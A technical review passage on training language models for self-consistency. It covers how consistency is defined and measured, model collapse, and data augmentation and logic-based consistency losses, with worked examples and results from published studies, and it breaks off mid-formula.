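# Training language models to give consistent answers: consistency losses, data augmentation and their cost

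## What self-consistency means and how it is measured

Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own answers to related inputs, whether or not the answers are true. Language models often contradict themselves. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) reported one such failure of self-consistency in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*: Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" When a model's answers conflict, it is hard to tell which one reflects what the model has learned.

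Since 2018 researchers have tried to reduce inconsistency through training, mostly in two ways. Data augmentation adds altered or generated examples, such as reworded questions, to the training data without changing the training procedure. A consistency loss changes the procedure by adding a penalty that grows as the model's outputs on related inputs disagree more. Both take computing power, and Mitchell and colleagues doubted that many practitioners had the resources to train very large models this way. Judging this work requires a definition of consistency, but researchers have not agreed on one. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other.

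### Agreement and accuracy

A model can be self-consistent and wrong. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT three wordings of a statement about who developed Yahoo! Messenger, and it filled in Microsoft every time. They therefore measure consistency and correctness separately.

Consistency and accuracy are still connected. When a question has a single right answer, two conflicting answers cannot both be true, so a contradiction reveals an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Consistency is appealing as a training target largely because it allows training on questions that no person has answered.

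High accuracy can hide considerable inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording varied. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, yet up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the majority result across wordings was correct only half a percentage point more often than the answer to the original wording, even though 31% of the sets contained a conflict, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Faulty paraphrases probably explain only part of the inconsistency, since human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the pairs they checked asked the same thing. The true rate of contradiction may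 even be higher, because on factual questions the researchers compared grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers counted as consistent.

"Self-consistency" also refers to a decoding method, a way of getting an answer from a trained model, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many lines of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. It doesn't change the model, and it only compares answers to a single prompt, so large majorities of the samples could still answer NBC to one wording of a question and ABC to another.

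### Invariance and implication

Related questions constrain each other in different ways. One such constraint is invariance, meaning that paraphrasing a question should not change the model's answer. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" call for the same completion, so a model that fills in NBC for one and ABC for the other is inconsistent. If f(x) is the model's answer to x and g paraphrases x, invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x).

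One answer can imply another even when the two look different. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. Their example is a model that answers "red" to "What color is the balloon?" and "no" to "Is the balloon red?" The answer "red" implies "yes" to the second question, which makes the second an entailed question. The constraint is weaker in the other direction, since answering "no" to the second question rules out only red.

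Several answers together can also imply another, as in the sparrow example. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is travelling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. A BERT-based model scored about 90% on a standard test of this task, but it missed the final contradiction in about 46% of the sentence triples where it had predicted the first two relations.

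One recent model had far more trouble with logical rewriting than with plain rewording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with an original and four variants. GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, got both the original and the variant right in 98.7% of cases when the variant only put the sentence into the passive voice. The figure fell to 84.6% for double negation ("Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?") and to 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The high score for the passive voice may not extend to paraphrase in general, because the questions allow only "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and many of them state the facts needed for the answer. Faghih and colleagues tested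 older models, but used open questions that required recall or calculation.

### Scoring answers one at a time or together

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss, a quantity that is large when the output is bad. Developers first train a model on a great mass of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and training tries to make

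Σ log p(y | x)

as large as possible, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. Reinforcement learning instead gives a reward to whatever output the model produces. Either way, each term in the sum concerns one input and one output. "Red" and "no" enter as two separate terms, and neither term registers the clash.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for the relation itself. They define a consistency function φ that takes several inputs together with the model's outputs and returns a single score. Training then tries to raise the expected value of that score over the outputs that the model produces:

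E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

In its simplest form, φ is 0 when the outputs are consistent and −1 when they are not. Outputs are consistent if a relation S holds among them whenever a relation R holds among the inputs. For paraphrases, R holds when the questions mean the same thing, and S holds when the answers do. In the balloon example, R holds between the question about the balloon's colour and the question about whether it is red, and S rules out answering "red" to the first and "no" to the second. The same definition applies to a chat model whose answers drift towards the user's stated opinion.

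φ would be redundant for a model that had learned the right answer to every question, since its answers would satisfy all these relations without being trained on them. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency may emerge from ordinary training at scale, but only if the data cover enough of the related inputs. They add that contradictions persist even though developers have nearly used up the text that is easy to obtain. Data augmentation is one way to supply the missing coverage while still scoring each answer alone. A consistency loss usually adds a second term, so that training maximises L + λE[φ], where L is the ordinary objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. Written as a loss, the sum has its signs reversed.

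A score of 0 or −1 is awkward to train on. A small change in the weights usually leaves the model's top answer where it was, so the score does not move and gives no hint of which way to adjust. Elazar and colleagues got round this by comparing the probabilities behind the answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

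The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose that a model gives NBC a probability of 0.8 and ABC 0.2 under one wording (P), but 0.4 and 0.6 under another (Q). With natural logarithms, KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.335 and KL(Q ‖ P) about 0.382. Because the two directions differ, Elazar and colleagues add them, for a total of about 0.717. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it shrinks smoothly as they approach each other. Developers also use KL divergence to keep a model close to an earlier copy of itself during training.

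Consistency is easier to measure in masked language models than in generative ones. A masked model, such as BERT, fills in a blank using the words on both sides, so it gives one probability distribution over possible words for each wording of a query. A generative model, such as those in the GPT series, writes one word or word fragment at a time, and its answers may be many words long. Two answers can also mean the same thing in different words, such as "NBC" and "It was NBC", so researchers have to extract the final answer or have another model judge whether they agree.

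### Three measures and a case where they disagree

The simplest measure of invariance is pairwise agreement. A question asked in n wordings yields n(n−1)/2 pairs of answers, and the score is the share of pairs that match. Four wordings give six pairs, so if three answers agree and one differs, three pairs match and the score is 0.5.

Consistent accuracy is the share of facts that the model gets right under every wording tested. Ray and colleagues call it "perfect consistency", and Gu and Chen call it "family consistency". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of Gu and Chen's original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The names can mislead, because answers that agree but are wrong get no credit, as Mitchell and colleagues noted. For example, if a model answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions of a question whose answer was yes, Gu and Chen's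 measure would count the family as inconsistent even though the answers agree.

For implication, Li and colleagues count how often a model breaks rules such as "if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A." Their global violation rate is the share of all cases in which a rule is broken, and their conditional rate is the share among only those cases where the "if" part of a rule holds. For a BERT model trained on two full datasets, the global rate for this rule was 18.1% and the conditional rate was 59.6%. The rates differ because the model predicted no contradiction in either direction for about seven in ten pairs, so the rule did not apply to them. A model that never predicted a contradiction would have a global rate of zero for this rule.

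Suppose two models each complete four wordings of a statement about which network first showed Seinfeld (NBC) and four about Homeland (Showtime). Each model then answers "Was it first shown on NBC?" for both programmes. To follow the consistency rule, a model that names NBC for a programme under the first wording must answer yes for that programme.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seinfeld, four wordings | NBC, NBC, NBC, NBC | NBC, NBC, NBC, NBC |
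| Homeland, four wordings | Showtime, Showtime, Showtime, HBO | NBC, NBC, NBC, NBC |
| "Was it first shown on NBC?" (Seinfeld, Homeland) | no, no | yes, yes |
| Accuracy on the first wording | 100% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 75% | 100% |
| Consistent accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Applicable rules violated | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Model A plainly holds more information about television. Because Model B answers NBC for every programme, it scores higher than Model A on pairwise agreement and on rules, and ties with it on consistent accuracy.

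One correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) uses Fleiss' kappa, which is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). P is the observed pairwise agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model drew its answers at random with the same overall frequencies. Model A scores 0.58. Model B's kappa is undefined because P and Pₑ are both 1. If Model B had answered Showtime once for Homeland, its raw agreement would equal Model A's 75%, but its kappa would be −0.14.

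### Collapse

A published test included a baseline similar to Model B. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of reworded fill-in-the-blank statements about facts such as birthplaces and television networks. They compared language models with a baseline that ignores the subject of the statement and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact, so it gives everyone the same birthplace. The baseline scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. Its consistent accuracy was also 23.1%, higher than that of three of the seven language models in the same comparison, so even this stricter measure does not reliably identify a model that ignores the subject.

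Collapse happens when training makes a model consistent by leading it to give the same answer to everything. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement is then at its maximum. A loss that measures only disagreement is therefore at its minimum and does not push the model back towards useful answers. Rules that involve negation prevent some forms of collapse, since a model that always answers yes will contradict itself on "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?", but a model that always answers "cannot be determined" satisfies these rules too. To prevent collapse, Pres and colleagues pair φ with an ordinary objective that scores each answer against known data or rewards.

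## Adding related questions to the training data, 2019

Much of the early work on consistency in question answering used visual question answering (VQA) models, which answer questions about a picture, and reading-comprehension models, which answer questions about a paragraph. Researchers tested VQA models mainly on a dataset also called VQA, and reading-comprehension models on SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase copied from the paragraph. In 2019 three groups tried to make such models more consistent by training them on extra questions related to the ones in the dataset.

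### Why researchers started with the data

Many inconsistencies seemed to come from gaps in the training questions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched automatically for small rewordings that turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. For one VQA model, changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and changing "What" to "Which" before a noun made 3.9% wrong. The training set had no questions of the "Which" form. Retraining on data that included such rewordings made these errors much rarer without lowering accuracy.

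The datasets also allowed shortcuts. In one popular version of VQA, a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and be right 87% of the time, and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A model that relies on such patterns can score well on single questions but contradict itself on related ones. Extra questions make the shortcuts work less often. A model that favours "yes" will be wrong about "Is this a kitchen?" when the picture shows a bathroom.

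Augmentation was also convenient. It changes only the training data, so it works with any model. The answer to a new question often follows from a known answer, in which case people don't have to label the new example.

### Implied questions written by rule

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program that turns a question and its answer into a new question with an implied answer. The program analyses the grammar of the original and rearranges it. From "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom", it can produce three questions:

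- "Is this a bathroom?" (yes), which is equivalent to the original answer;
- "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (yes), which must hold if the original answer is right;
- "Is this a kitchen?" (no), which the original answer rules out.

The program finds rival answers, such as "kitchen", by searching WordNet, a database of word meanings, for other words in the same category. Yes/no questions don't suit SQuAD, so there the program generates a question about a different part of the same statement. For example, "When did Zhenjin die?" with the answer "1285" becomes "Who died in 1285?" with the answer "Zhenjin". The program found at least one implied question for 67.3% of the VQA examples and 73.2% of the SQuAD examples.

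Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether the implications were valid by showing crowd workers the original question and answer without the picture or paragraph. The workers had to answer the implied question or abstain. For VQA, they answered 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered only 13% of a control set of other questions about the same pictures. The results for SQuAD were similar.

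To measure consistency, the researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly and counted how often it also answered the implied question correctly. Three VQA models averaged between 72.5% and 75.0%, and four SQuAD models between 70.9% and 72.9%. The VQA models did well on questions about things that must be true given the original answer (87–92%), but scored 42–50%, no better than chance, on questions about things it rules out. They did worst when the original answer was a number. After correctly answering "1" to "How many birds?", a model would often answer "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" The three models avoided this mistake in only 22% to 35% of cases, and the model with a counting component scored lowest. Numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers in the dataset but in only 0.3% of the questions, so the models had probably learned to produce numbers without learning to handle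 them in questions.

To make the models more consistent, Ribeiro and colleagues added one implied question for each training example, if the program could generate one, and trained the models on the enlarged set. They then tested the models on held-back questions from the program and on about 4,300 implied questions written by crowd workers. The consistency of the VQA models rose from 72–75% to 94–95% on the program's questions, but only from 72–74% to 76–78% on the crowd workers' questions. The consistency of the SQuAD models rose by 7 to 9 percentage points on the program's questions and changed by between −0.1 and +5.2 points on the crowd workers' questions. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points for VQA and 1.5 points for SQuAD.

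Most of the improvement on the program's questions did not carry over to questions that people wrote. The program generated the held-back questions with the same rules as the added training questions, so a model could improve by getting used to their form. Crowd workers used negation, spelled out numbers, made comparisons, and relied on common sense. One worker derived "Do the buses have 2 levels?" from the fact that the buses were double-deckers. Still, some of the benefit extended beyond the program's own style. On GQA, a separate set of questions about pictures, one model's consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, while its accuracy fell by one point.

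Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that augmentation can introduce new biases and can never cover every implication or wording. They hoped later models would be consistent by design. A consistency loss is one step in that direction. In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) combined such a loss with questions derived by logical rules, but the added questions brought most of the gain.

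### Rewordings generated during training

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, worked on invariance instead of implication. Annotators wrote three rewordings of each of 40,504 VQA questions, which the researchers kept for testing. For training, they paired the VQA model with a second network that generates questions. The VQA model answers a question, the second network tries to reconstruct the question from that answer and the picture, and the VQA model then answers the reconstructed question, which often has a new wording. The loss has three parts:

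L = L_answer(A, A′) + λ_G L_question(Q, Q′) + λ_C L_cycle(A, A″)

Here A is the right answer, A′ is the model's answer to the original question Q, Q′ is the generated question, and A″ is the model's answer to Q′. The weights λ_G and λ_C were 1 and 0.5. The last term is called a consistency loss, but it compares A″ with the right answer rather than with A′, so it penalises errors, not disagreement between the model's two answers. Shah and colleagues liken the method to data augmentation during training.

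Generated questions were useful only after filtering. The method keeps a generated question if the model answers it correctly or if the model's internal representation of it is very similar to that of the original. Bottom-up top-down attention, a widely used VQA model, reached 65.5% validation accuracy with the filter, compared with 65.4% originally, but fell to 60.8% without it because many generated questions differed in meaning from the originals. The researchers also left the last part of the loss switched off for the first 5,500 training steps, since two untrained networks could otherwise reduce it by producing useless output that matched.

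The main measure was how often a model answered all four wordings of a question correctly. Shah and colleagues raised this from 34.5% to 42.6% for the bottom-up top-down model, and reported a rise from 39.9% to 48.2% for BAN, the strongest model. They also reported how often a model correctly answered every wording in a random set of two or three of the four. Under this scoring, the drop from three wordings to four cannot exceed the drop from two to three. BAN's baseline scores fall by 5.6 points and then by 7.6, so at least one of them, possibly the 39.9%, must be wrong.

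The figures for the bottom-up top-down model don't have this problem, and they point to a real gain in consistency. Its accuracy on single questions rose by only about one point, from 60.6% to 61.7%. If its errors had been independent across wordings, the share of questions answered correctly in all four wordings would also have risen by about one point. That share actually rose by eight points, so correct answers became more concentrated on the same questions.

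### The two ConVQA question sets

Ray and colleagues also used a learned question generator with a filter, but they generated entailed questions, whose answers can differ from the answer to the original question. They built ConVQA, which has two parts, to test the result.

The logical part comes from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which annotators had recorded objects, their properties and their relations. A program treats each record as one visual fact and fills in templates to generate several questions about it. For a white cup, the questions are what colour the cup is, whether it is white, and whether it is some other colour, such as black. The program produced 880,141 questions with answers, in 255,910 sets, an average of 3.4 per set. Some answers are wrong because the program may mark an object as absent when the annotators just didn't record it. Ray and colleagues therefore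 report results only on a smaller test set, covering 725 pictures, from which crowd workers had removed incorrect and unnatural questions.

For the human-written part, crowd workers started from existing VQA questions and wrote related ones that take common sense to answer. The researchers asked them not to merely swap words. For a picture of a vegetarian pizza, "Is it a vegetarian pizza?" (yes) might go with "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" (no), which requires knowing that pepperoni is meat. This part is much smaller, with about 3.5 questions for each of 6,439 pictures. After removing pictures that overlapped with the logical training set, the researchers used 1,568 for training and 1,590 for testing.

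### The Consistency Teacher Module

Ray and colleagues' training method, the Consistency Teacher Module, consists of two networks that they train beforehand and then freeze while training the VQA model.

The question generator takes a picture, a question and its known answer, and generates a new question about the same fact. It was trained on the logical training questions. A second version was also trained on Visual Genome's human-written questions to add variety.

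The consistency checker takes the picture and two questions with their answers, and classifies the pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. The researchers trained it only on the logical questions. They took consistent pairs from sets of matching questions, made inconsistent pairs by flipping "yes" and "no" or replacing an object in the recorded fact, and made unrelated pairs by combining questions about different facts.

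In one of Ray and colleagues' examples, a picture of a tennis player comes with the question "Who is on court?" and the known answer "man". The generator produces a new question, "Is tennis court empty?", and the VQA model answers "no". The checker compares the two question-answer pairs and classifies them as consistent, since a court with a man on it is not empty. If the VQA model gave its answer a probability above 0.7, the training procedure treats "no" as the correct answer and updates the model as it would for a question from the dataset. The procedure makes no update if the checker classifies the pairs as inconsistent or unrelated, or if the probability is 0.7 or lower.

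The target "no" comes from the VQA model, not from a person, which makes it a pseudo-label. In the caption to their diagram of the module, however, Ray and colleagues describe the training as reinforcement learning with consistency as the reward. Their *Supplementary* document also speaks of rewarding the model, and adds that the checker must be more than 90% confident that the pair is consistent. The two descriptions can amount to the same thing. Let q′ be the generated question, a′ the model's answer, and r a reward of 1 if the answer passes both tests and 0 if it does not. A simple form of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase

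r · log p(a′ | picture, q′)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary supervised objective with a′ as the target. When r is 0, nothing changes.

The module never trains the model directly on a contradiction. In another example from Ray and colleagues, the known answer is that a curtain is brown, and the VQA model answers "yes" to "Is curtain white?" The checker correctly rejects the pair, so the model learns nothing from it. They reason that after a rejection the right answer is unclear. This is true for open questions, but when a reliable checker rejects one answer to a yes/no question, the other must be right. The module only strengthens answers that the model already gives with some confidence, so any correction of the model's contradictions has to come indirectly, by generalisation from those answers.

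### Results on ConVQA

The base model was the bottom-up top-down model that Shah and colleagues also used. Ray and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on various sets of questions with fine-tuning that included the module. They call consistent accuracy "perfect consistency", and it is counted here over sets of related questions. Accuracy is the share of single questions answered correctly. The second-to-last row comes from the *Supplementary* document.

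| Training | Logical: perfect consistency | Logical: accuracy | Human-written: perfect consistency | Human-written: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VQA model | 36.25% | 70.34% | 26.13% | 60.03% |
| Fine-tuned on human-written questions | 34.54% | 69.48% | 26.39% | 60.07% |
| Fine-tuned on logical and human-written questions | 54.68% | 83.16% | 24.70% | 59.60% |
| Same questions, with the module | 54.60% | 82.79% | 25.94% | 60.78% |
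| Fine-tuned on logical, human-written and Visual Genome questions | 36.40% | 70.94% | 25.22% | 59.56% |
| Same questions, with the module | 47.91% | 79.95% | 26.52% | 60.66% |
| Same questions, with the module and the more varied generator | 51.41% | 81.37% | 27.49% | 60.15% |

Plain fine-tuning on the logical and human-written questions raised perfect consistency on the logical test by 18 points, and adding the module produced no further gain. On the human-written test, the same fine-tuning lowered perfect consistency from 26.13% to 24.70%. As in the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, training on questions from a template helped the models with that template far more than with questions written by people. The human-written training questions hardly helped either, but they covered only 1,568 pictures.

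The module had its largest effect in the last three rows. Adding Visual Genome's questions to the fine-tuning data removed almost all of the gain on the logical test, and adding the module restored most of it, bringing the result to 51.41%. The module's generator had learned from logical questions, so the module may simply have put more questions of that type back into the training data.

On the human-written test, the module's best score was 27.49%. That is 2.27 points above fine-tuning on the same questions without the module, but only 1.36 points above the original model, which had no consistency training. If the test has about one set of questions per picture, 1.36 points is about 20 sets out of nearly 1,600, which could easily be due to chance. Ray and colleagues explain in the *Supplementary* document that scores vary somewhat between runs because the module picks its starting questions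 at random, and that the published numbers come from the first run. They report similar gains over the fine-tuned models in almost every run, but give no figures for the variation.

The checker was probably one reason for the small gains. It classified 90% of the logical test pairs correctly, but only 64% of a mixture that included human-written ones, where guessing would give 33%. Ray and colleagues therefore accepted a pair only when the checker's confidence was above 90%. At that threshold, 70.38% of the accepted pairs were actually consistent. Requiring the VQA model to be confident removed some bad questions, but not all. In one published example, the known fact is that a man is wearing sneakers, and the checker accepts "street" as a consistent answer to the generated question "Where is this photo?", although sneakers do not imply a street.

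Greater accuracy alone can also raise perfect consistency, since a set counts only if every answer in it is right. If a model's errors are independent and each set has three questions, the rise in accuracy on the logical test from 70.34% to 83.16% would lift perfect consistency from about 35% to about 58%. The measured rise, from 36.25% to 54.68%, is no larger, so it is not evidence of any gain in consistency beyond what greater accuracy alone would produce.

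Mitchell and colleagues' method of correcting answers without retraining raised one model's perfect consistency on the logical questions from 36.0% to 40.9%. They accept this measure as a reasonable stand-in for consistency, arguing that the sets are built so that any wrong answer in a set reveals an inconsistency. This is true only if the model answers another question in the set correctly. Ray and colleagues give an example from their own trained model in which the picture shows a small child. The model answers that the child is large, that it is not small, and, when asked its size directly, that it is large. These answers agree with each other, but the set scores zero because all three are wrong.

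In the human-written results, the version of the module with the highest perfect consistency, 27.49%, was less accurate on single questions than the version that scored 25.94%, so the gain in consistency may not come from accuracy alone. But the accuracy gap is only 0.63 points, and each score comes from a single run.

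## Putting logical rules into the loss, from 2018

In the training methods of 2019, Shah and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one, and Ray and colleagues' module discarded the pairs that its checker rejected. Neither method penalised contradictions themselves. Another line of work states the relation between two answers as a logical rule and penalises the model for breaking it. This work began in 2018 with natural language inference, whose three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) obey rules that hold for any sentences. For example, if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Checking such a rule does not require the correct labels, so the training sentences can be unlabelled.

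### Searching for sentences that break a rule

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, used five rules. Every sentence entails itself, contradiction is symmetric, and entailment is transitive. The other two rules state that if A entails B, or is neutral towards it, then B does not contradict A. Each rule has a condition and a conclusion, and the penalty is

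max(0, p(condition) − p(conclusion))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "A contradicts B" but 0.2 to "B contradicts A", the penalty is 0.6. When a condition has two parts, the method uses the smaller of their probabilities.

A search program edits existing sentences by changing a word or by deleting or inserting a phrase, and keeps the edits that make the penalty large. A language model filters out nonsensical results. Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty on these sentences, and the search runs again for each batch of data. This improved the models' accuracy on test sets of such adversarial sentences by up to 79.6% in relative terms, and the models broke the rules far less often. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets did not reliably improve.

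### From a rule to a loss

Li and colleagues dropped the search and gave a general recipe for turning rules into losses. It replaces each statement with the probability that the model gives it, and each logical connective with arithmetic. If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, then

- "A and B" becomes a × b;
- "if A, then B" becomes min(1, b/a).

The second expression equals 1 when B is at least as probable as A, and falls towards 0 as B becomes less probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns it into a loss:

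max(0, log a − log b)

A labelled example can also be treated as a rule whose condition is always true. Then a is 1 and the loss is −log b, the ordinary training loss, so the same recipe yields both this loss and the consistency penalties.

For symmetry, let c(P,H) be the probability that sentence P contradicts sentence H. The rule runs in both directions, so the recipe multiplies two implications:

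min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P))

At least one factor is always 1, and the product is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Its negative logarithm is

L_sym = |log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|

If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005 give the same loss, even though both are very low. As a result, nearly every pair of sentences contributes to training. When Li and colleagues trained on randomly paired captions, the symmetry loss was above zero for about 98% of the pairs in the first pass.

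Transitivity concerns three sentences, P, H and Z, and Li and colleagues wrote four rules for it. One covers the earlier example in which John is on a train to Berlin (P), is travelling to Berlin (H) and is having lunch in Berlin (Z): if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Writing e for the probability of entailment, the penalty is

max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z))

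Suppose the model's three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The condition then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the penalty is log(0.72/0.3), or about 0.88. The penalty shows that the three judgements conflict, but not which one is wrong. It disappears if c(P,Z) rises to 0.72, but it also drops to 0.18 if the model halves c(H,Z) to 0.4, which makes a correct judgement worse.

The complete loss is

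L = L_labels + λ_sym L_sym + λ_tran L_tran

where the first term is the ordinary loss on labelled examples.

### Fewer violations, and fewer contradictions

Li and colleagues took a BERT model already fine-tuned on two labelled datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and fine-tuned it again with the penalties. For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned the baseline a second time, without the penalties. The symmetry penalty used swapped copies of the labelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled pairs of picture captions. The transitivity penalty used 100,000 unlabelled caption triples. The researchers measured violations on a separate set of captions. The conditional rate counts only cases where the rule's condition holds. Each figure is an average of three runs.

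| Training | Accuracy (SNLI / MultiNLI) | Symmetry violations (global / conditional) | Transitivity violations (global / conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned twice, no penalty | 90.3% / 84.0% | 19.3% / 59.7% | 4.5% / 15.2% |
| Symmetry penalty on swapped labelled pairs | 90.3% / 84.1% | 6.2% / 28.1% | 3.0% / 11.6% |
| Also on unlabelled pairs | 90.5% / 84.3% | 1.4% / 26.8% | 1.3% / 6.3% |
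| Also with the transitivity penalty | 90.2% / 84.2% | 1.1% / 25.5% | 0.6% / 4.2% |

The penalties hardly changed accuracy but sharply reduced violations. More labels would not have achieved this, since a model trained with the penalties on just 1% of the labels broke the symmetry rule in 7.8% of cases, far less often than the baseline trained on all of them.

Much of the improvement, however, came from the model predicting neutral more often. In one run for which Li and colleagues published full counts, BERT without the penalties predicted a contradiction in at least one order for 26,803 of the 100,000 test pairs. For 16,091 of those (60%), it did so in only one order, which breaks the rule. With the penalties, the counts fell to 5,327 and 1,302. If the violation rate had stayed at 60%, the drop in predicted contradictions alone would have reduced the violations to about 3,200.

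The effect is stronger for the rule in the Berlin example. Its global violation rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but its conditional rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. When the trained model predicted an entailment followed by a contradiction, it still missed the conclusion nearly half the time.

The shift may have been right for these captions, since most randomly paired sentences neither entail nor contradict each other. The captions are unlabelled, so this can't be checked directly, and Li and colleagues doubt that the standard test sets, where the three labels are equally common, can show whether it was right. They also found that without any labelled data, the penalties can make the model collapse to predicting neutral for every pair. Larger values of the weights λ lowered accuracy on held-out labelled data, so they chose the weights by accuracy alone.

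### Comparison questions

Swapping two sentences makes sense in natural language inference, but a question and its answer cannot trade places. Asai and Hajishirzi therefore generated the related questions first and then applied a penalty to each pair. They used three datasets:

- QuaRel has questions about how quantities compare. "Which planet would the sun appear larger?" (Mercury, not Earth) becomes the same question with "smaller" (Earth).
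- HotpotQA includes comparisons of two things described in a text. Asking which of two magazines Time Inc. owns becomes asking which one it does not own.
- WIQA asks about causes and effects. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood means more weathering, then a tsunami means more weathering.

The first two examples are symmetric: the program replaces a word with its opposite, from a small dictionary that annotators wrote, or adds or removes a negation, and the answer flips. The third is transitive. With a for the known answer to question q, and a′ for the derived answer to the generated question q′, the symmetry penalty is

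|log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′)|

The transitive penalty compares the product of the first two answers' probabilities with the probability of the derived one:

|log p(a₁ | q₁) + log p(a₂ | q₂) − log p(a₃ | q₃)|

Unlike Li and colleagues' version, this one can penalise a model that obeys the rule. If the first two probabilities are both 0.7 and the third is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.61, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Asai and Hajishirzi kept both penalties off early in training, while the model's predictions were still poor.

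The base model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives results on development data. F1, the score for HotpotQA, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct phrase.

| Training | WIQA: accuracy / violations | QuaRel: accuracy / violations | HotpotQA: F1 / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 74.9% / 12.0% | 81.1% / 19.2% | 75.5 / 65.2% |
| With ordinary word-level paraphrases | 75.2% / 12.3% | 83.3% / 14.5% | – |
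| With the penalty only | 75.8% / 11.4% | – | – |
| With logically derived questions | 76.3% / 6.0% | 84.5% / 13.3% | 78.0 / 6.3% |
| With derived questions and the penalty | 77.0% / 5.8% | 85.1% / 10.3% | 76.9 / 7.2% |

The derived questions accounted for most of the drop in violations. On HotpotQA they cut violations from 65.2% to 6.3%, and adding the penalty made both scores slightly worse. The penalty helped most on QuaRel, where it cut violations by another three points. Ordinary paraphrasing cut violations on QuaRel by 4.7 points, not much less than the 5.9 points from the derived questions, although Asai and Hajishirzi conclude that it brings no notable improvement.

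One likely reason for the penalty's small effect is that every derived question came with an answer. The ordinary loss already pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1 on both questions, and the penalty is zero when both reach 1. In their experiment, Li and colleagues could also apply the penalty to sentences without labels.

The derived questions were especially useful when labels were scarce. With a fifth of the QuaRel training data, they raised accuracy from 56.4% to 69.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 70.9%.

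### Implications between questions about pictures

Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, applied a penalty to pairs of questions already in a dataset. If a horse is white, then it is not brown. Let π₁ be the probability that the model gives to "white" when asked for the colour, and π₂ the probability that it gives to "no" when asked whether the horse is brown. The loss is

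−(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

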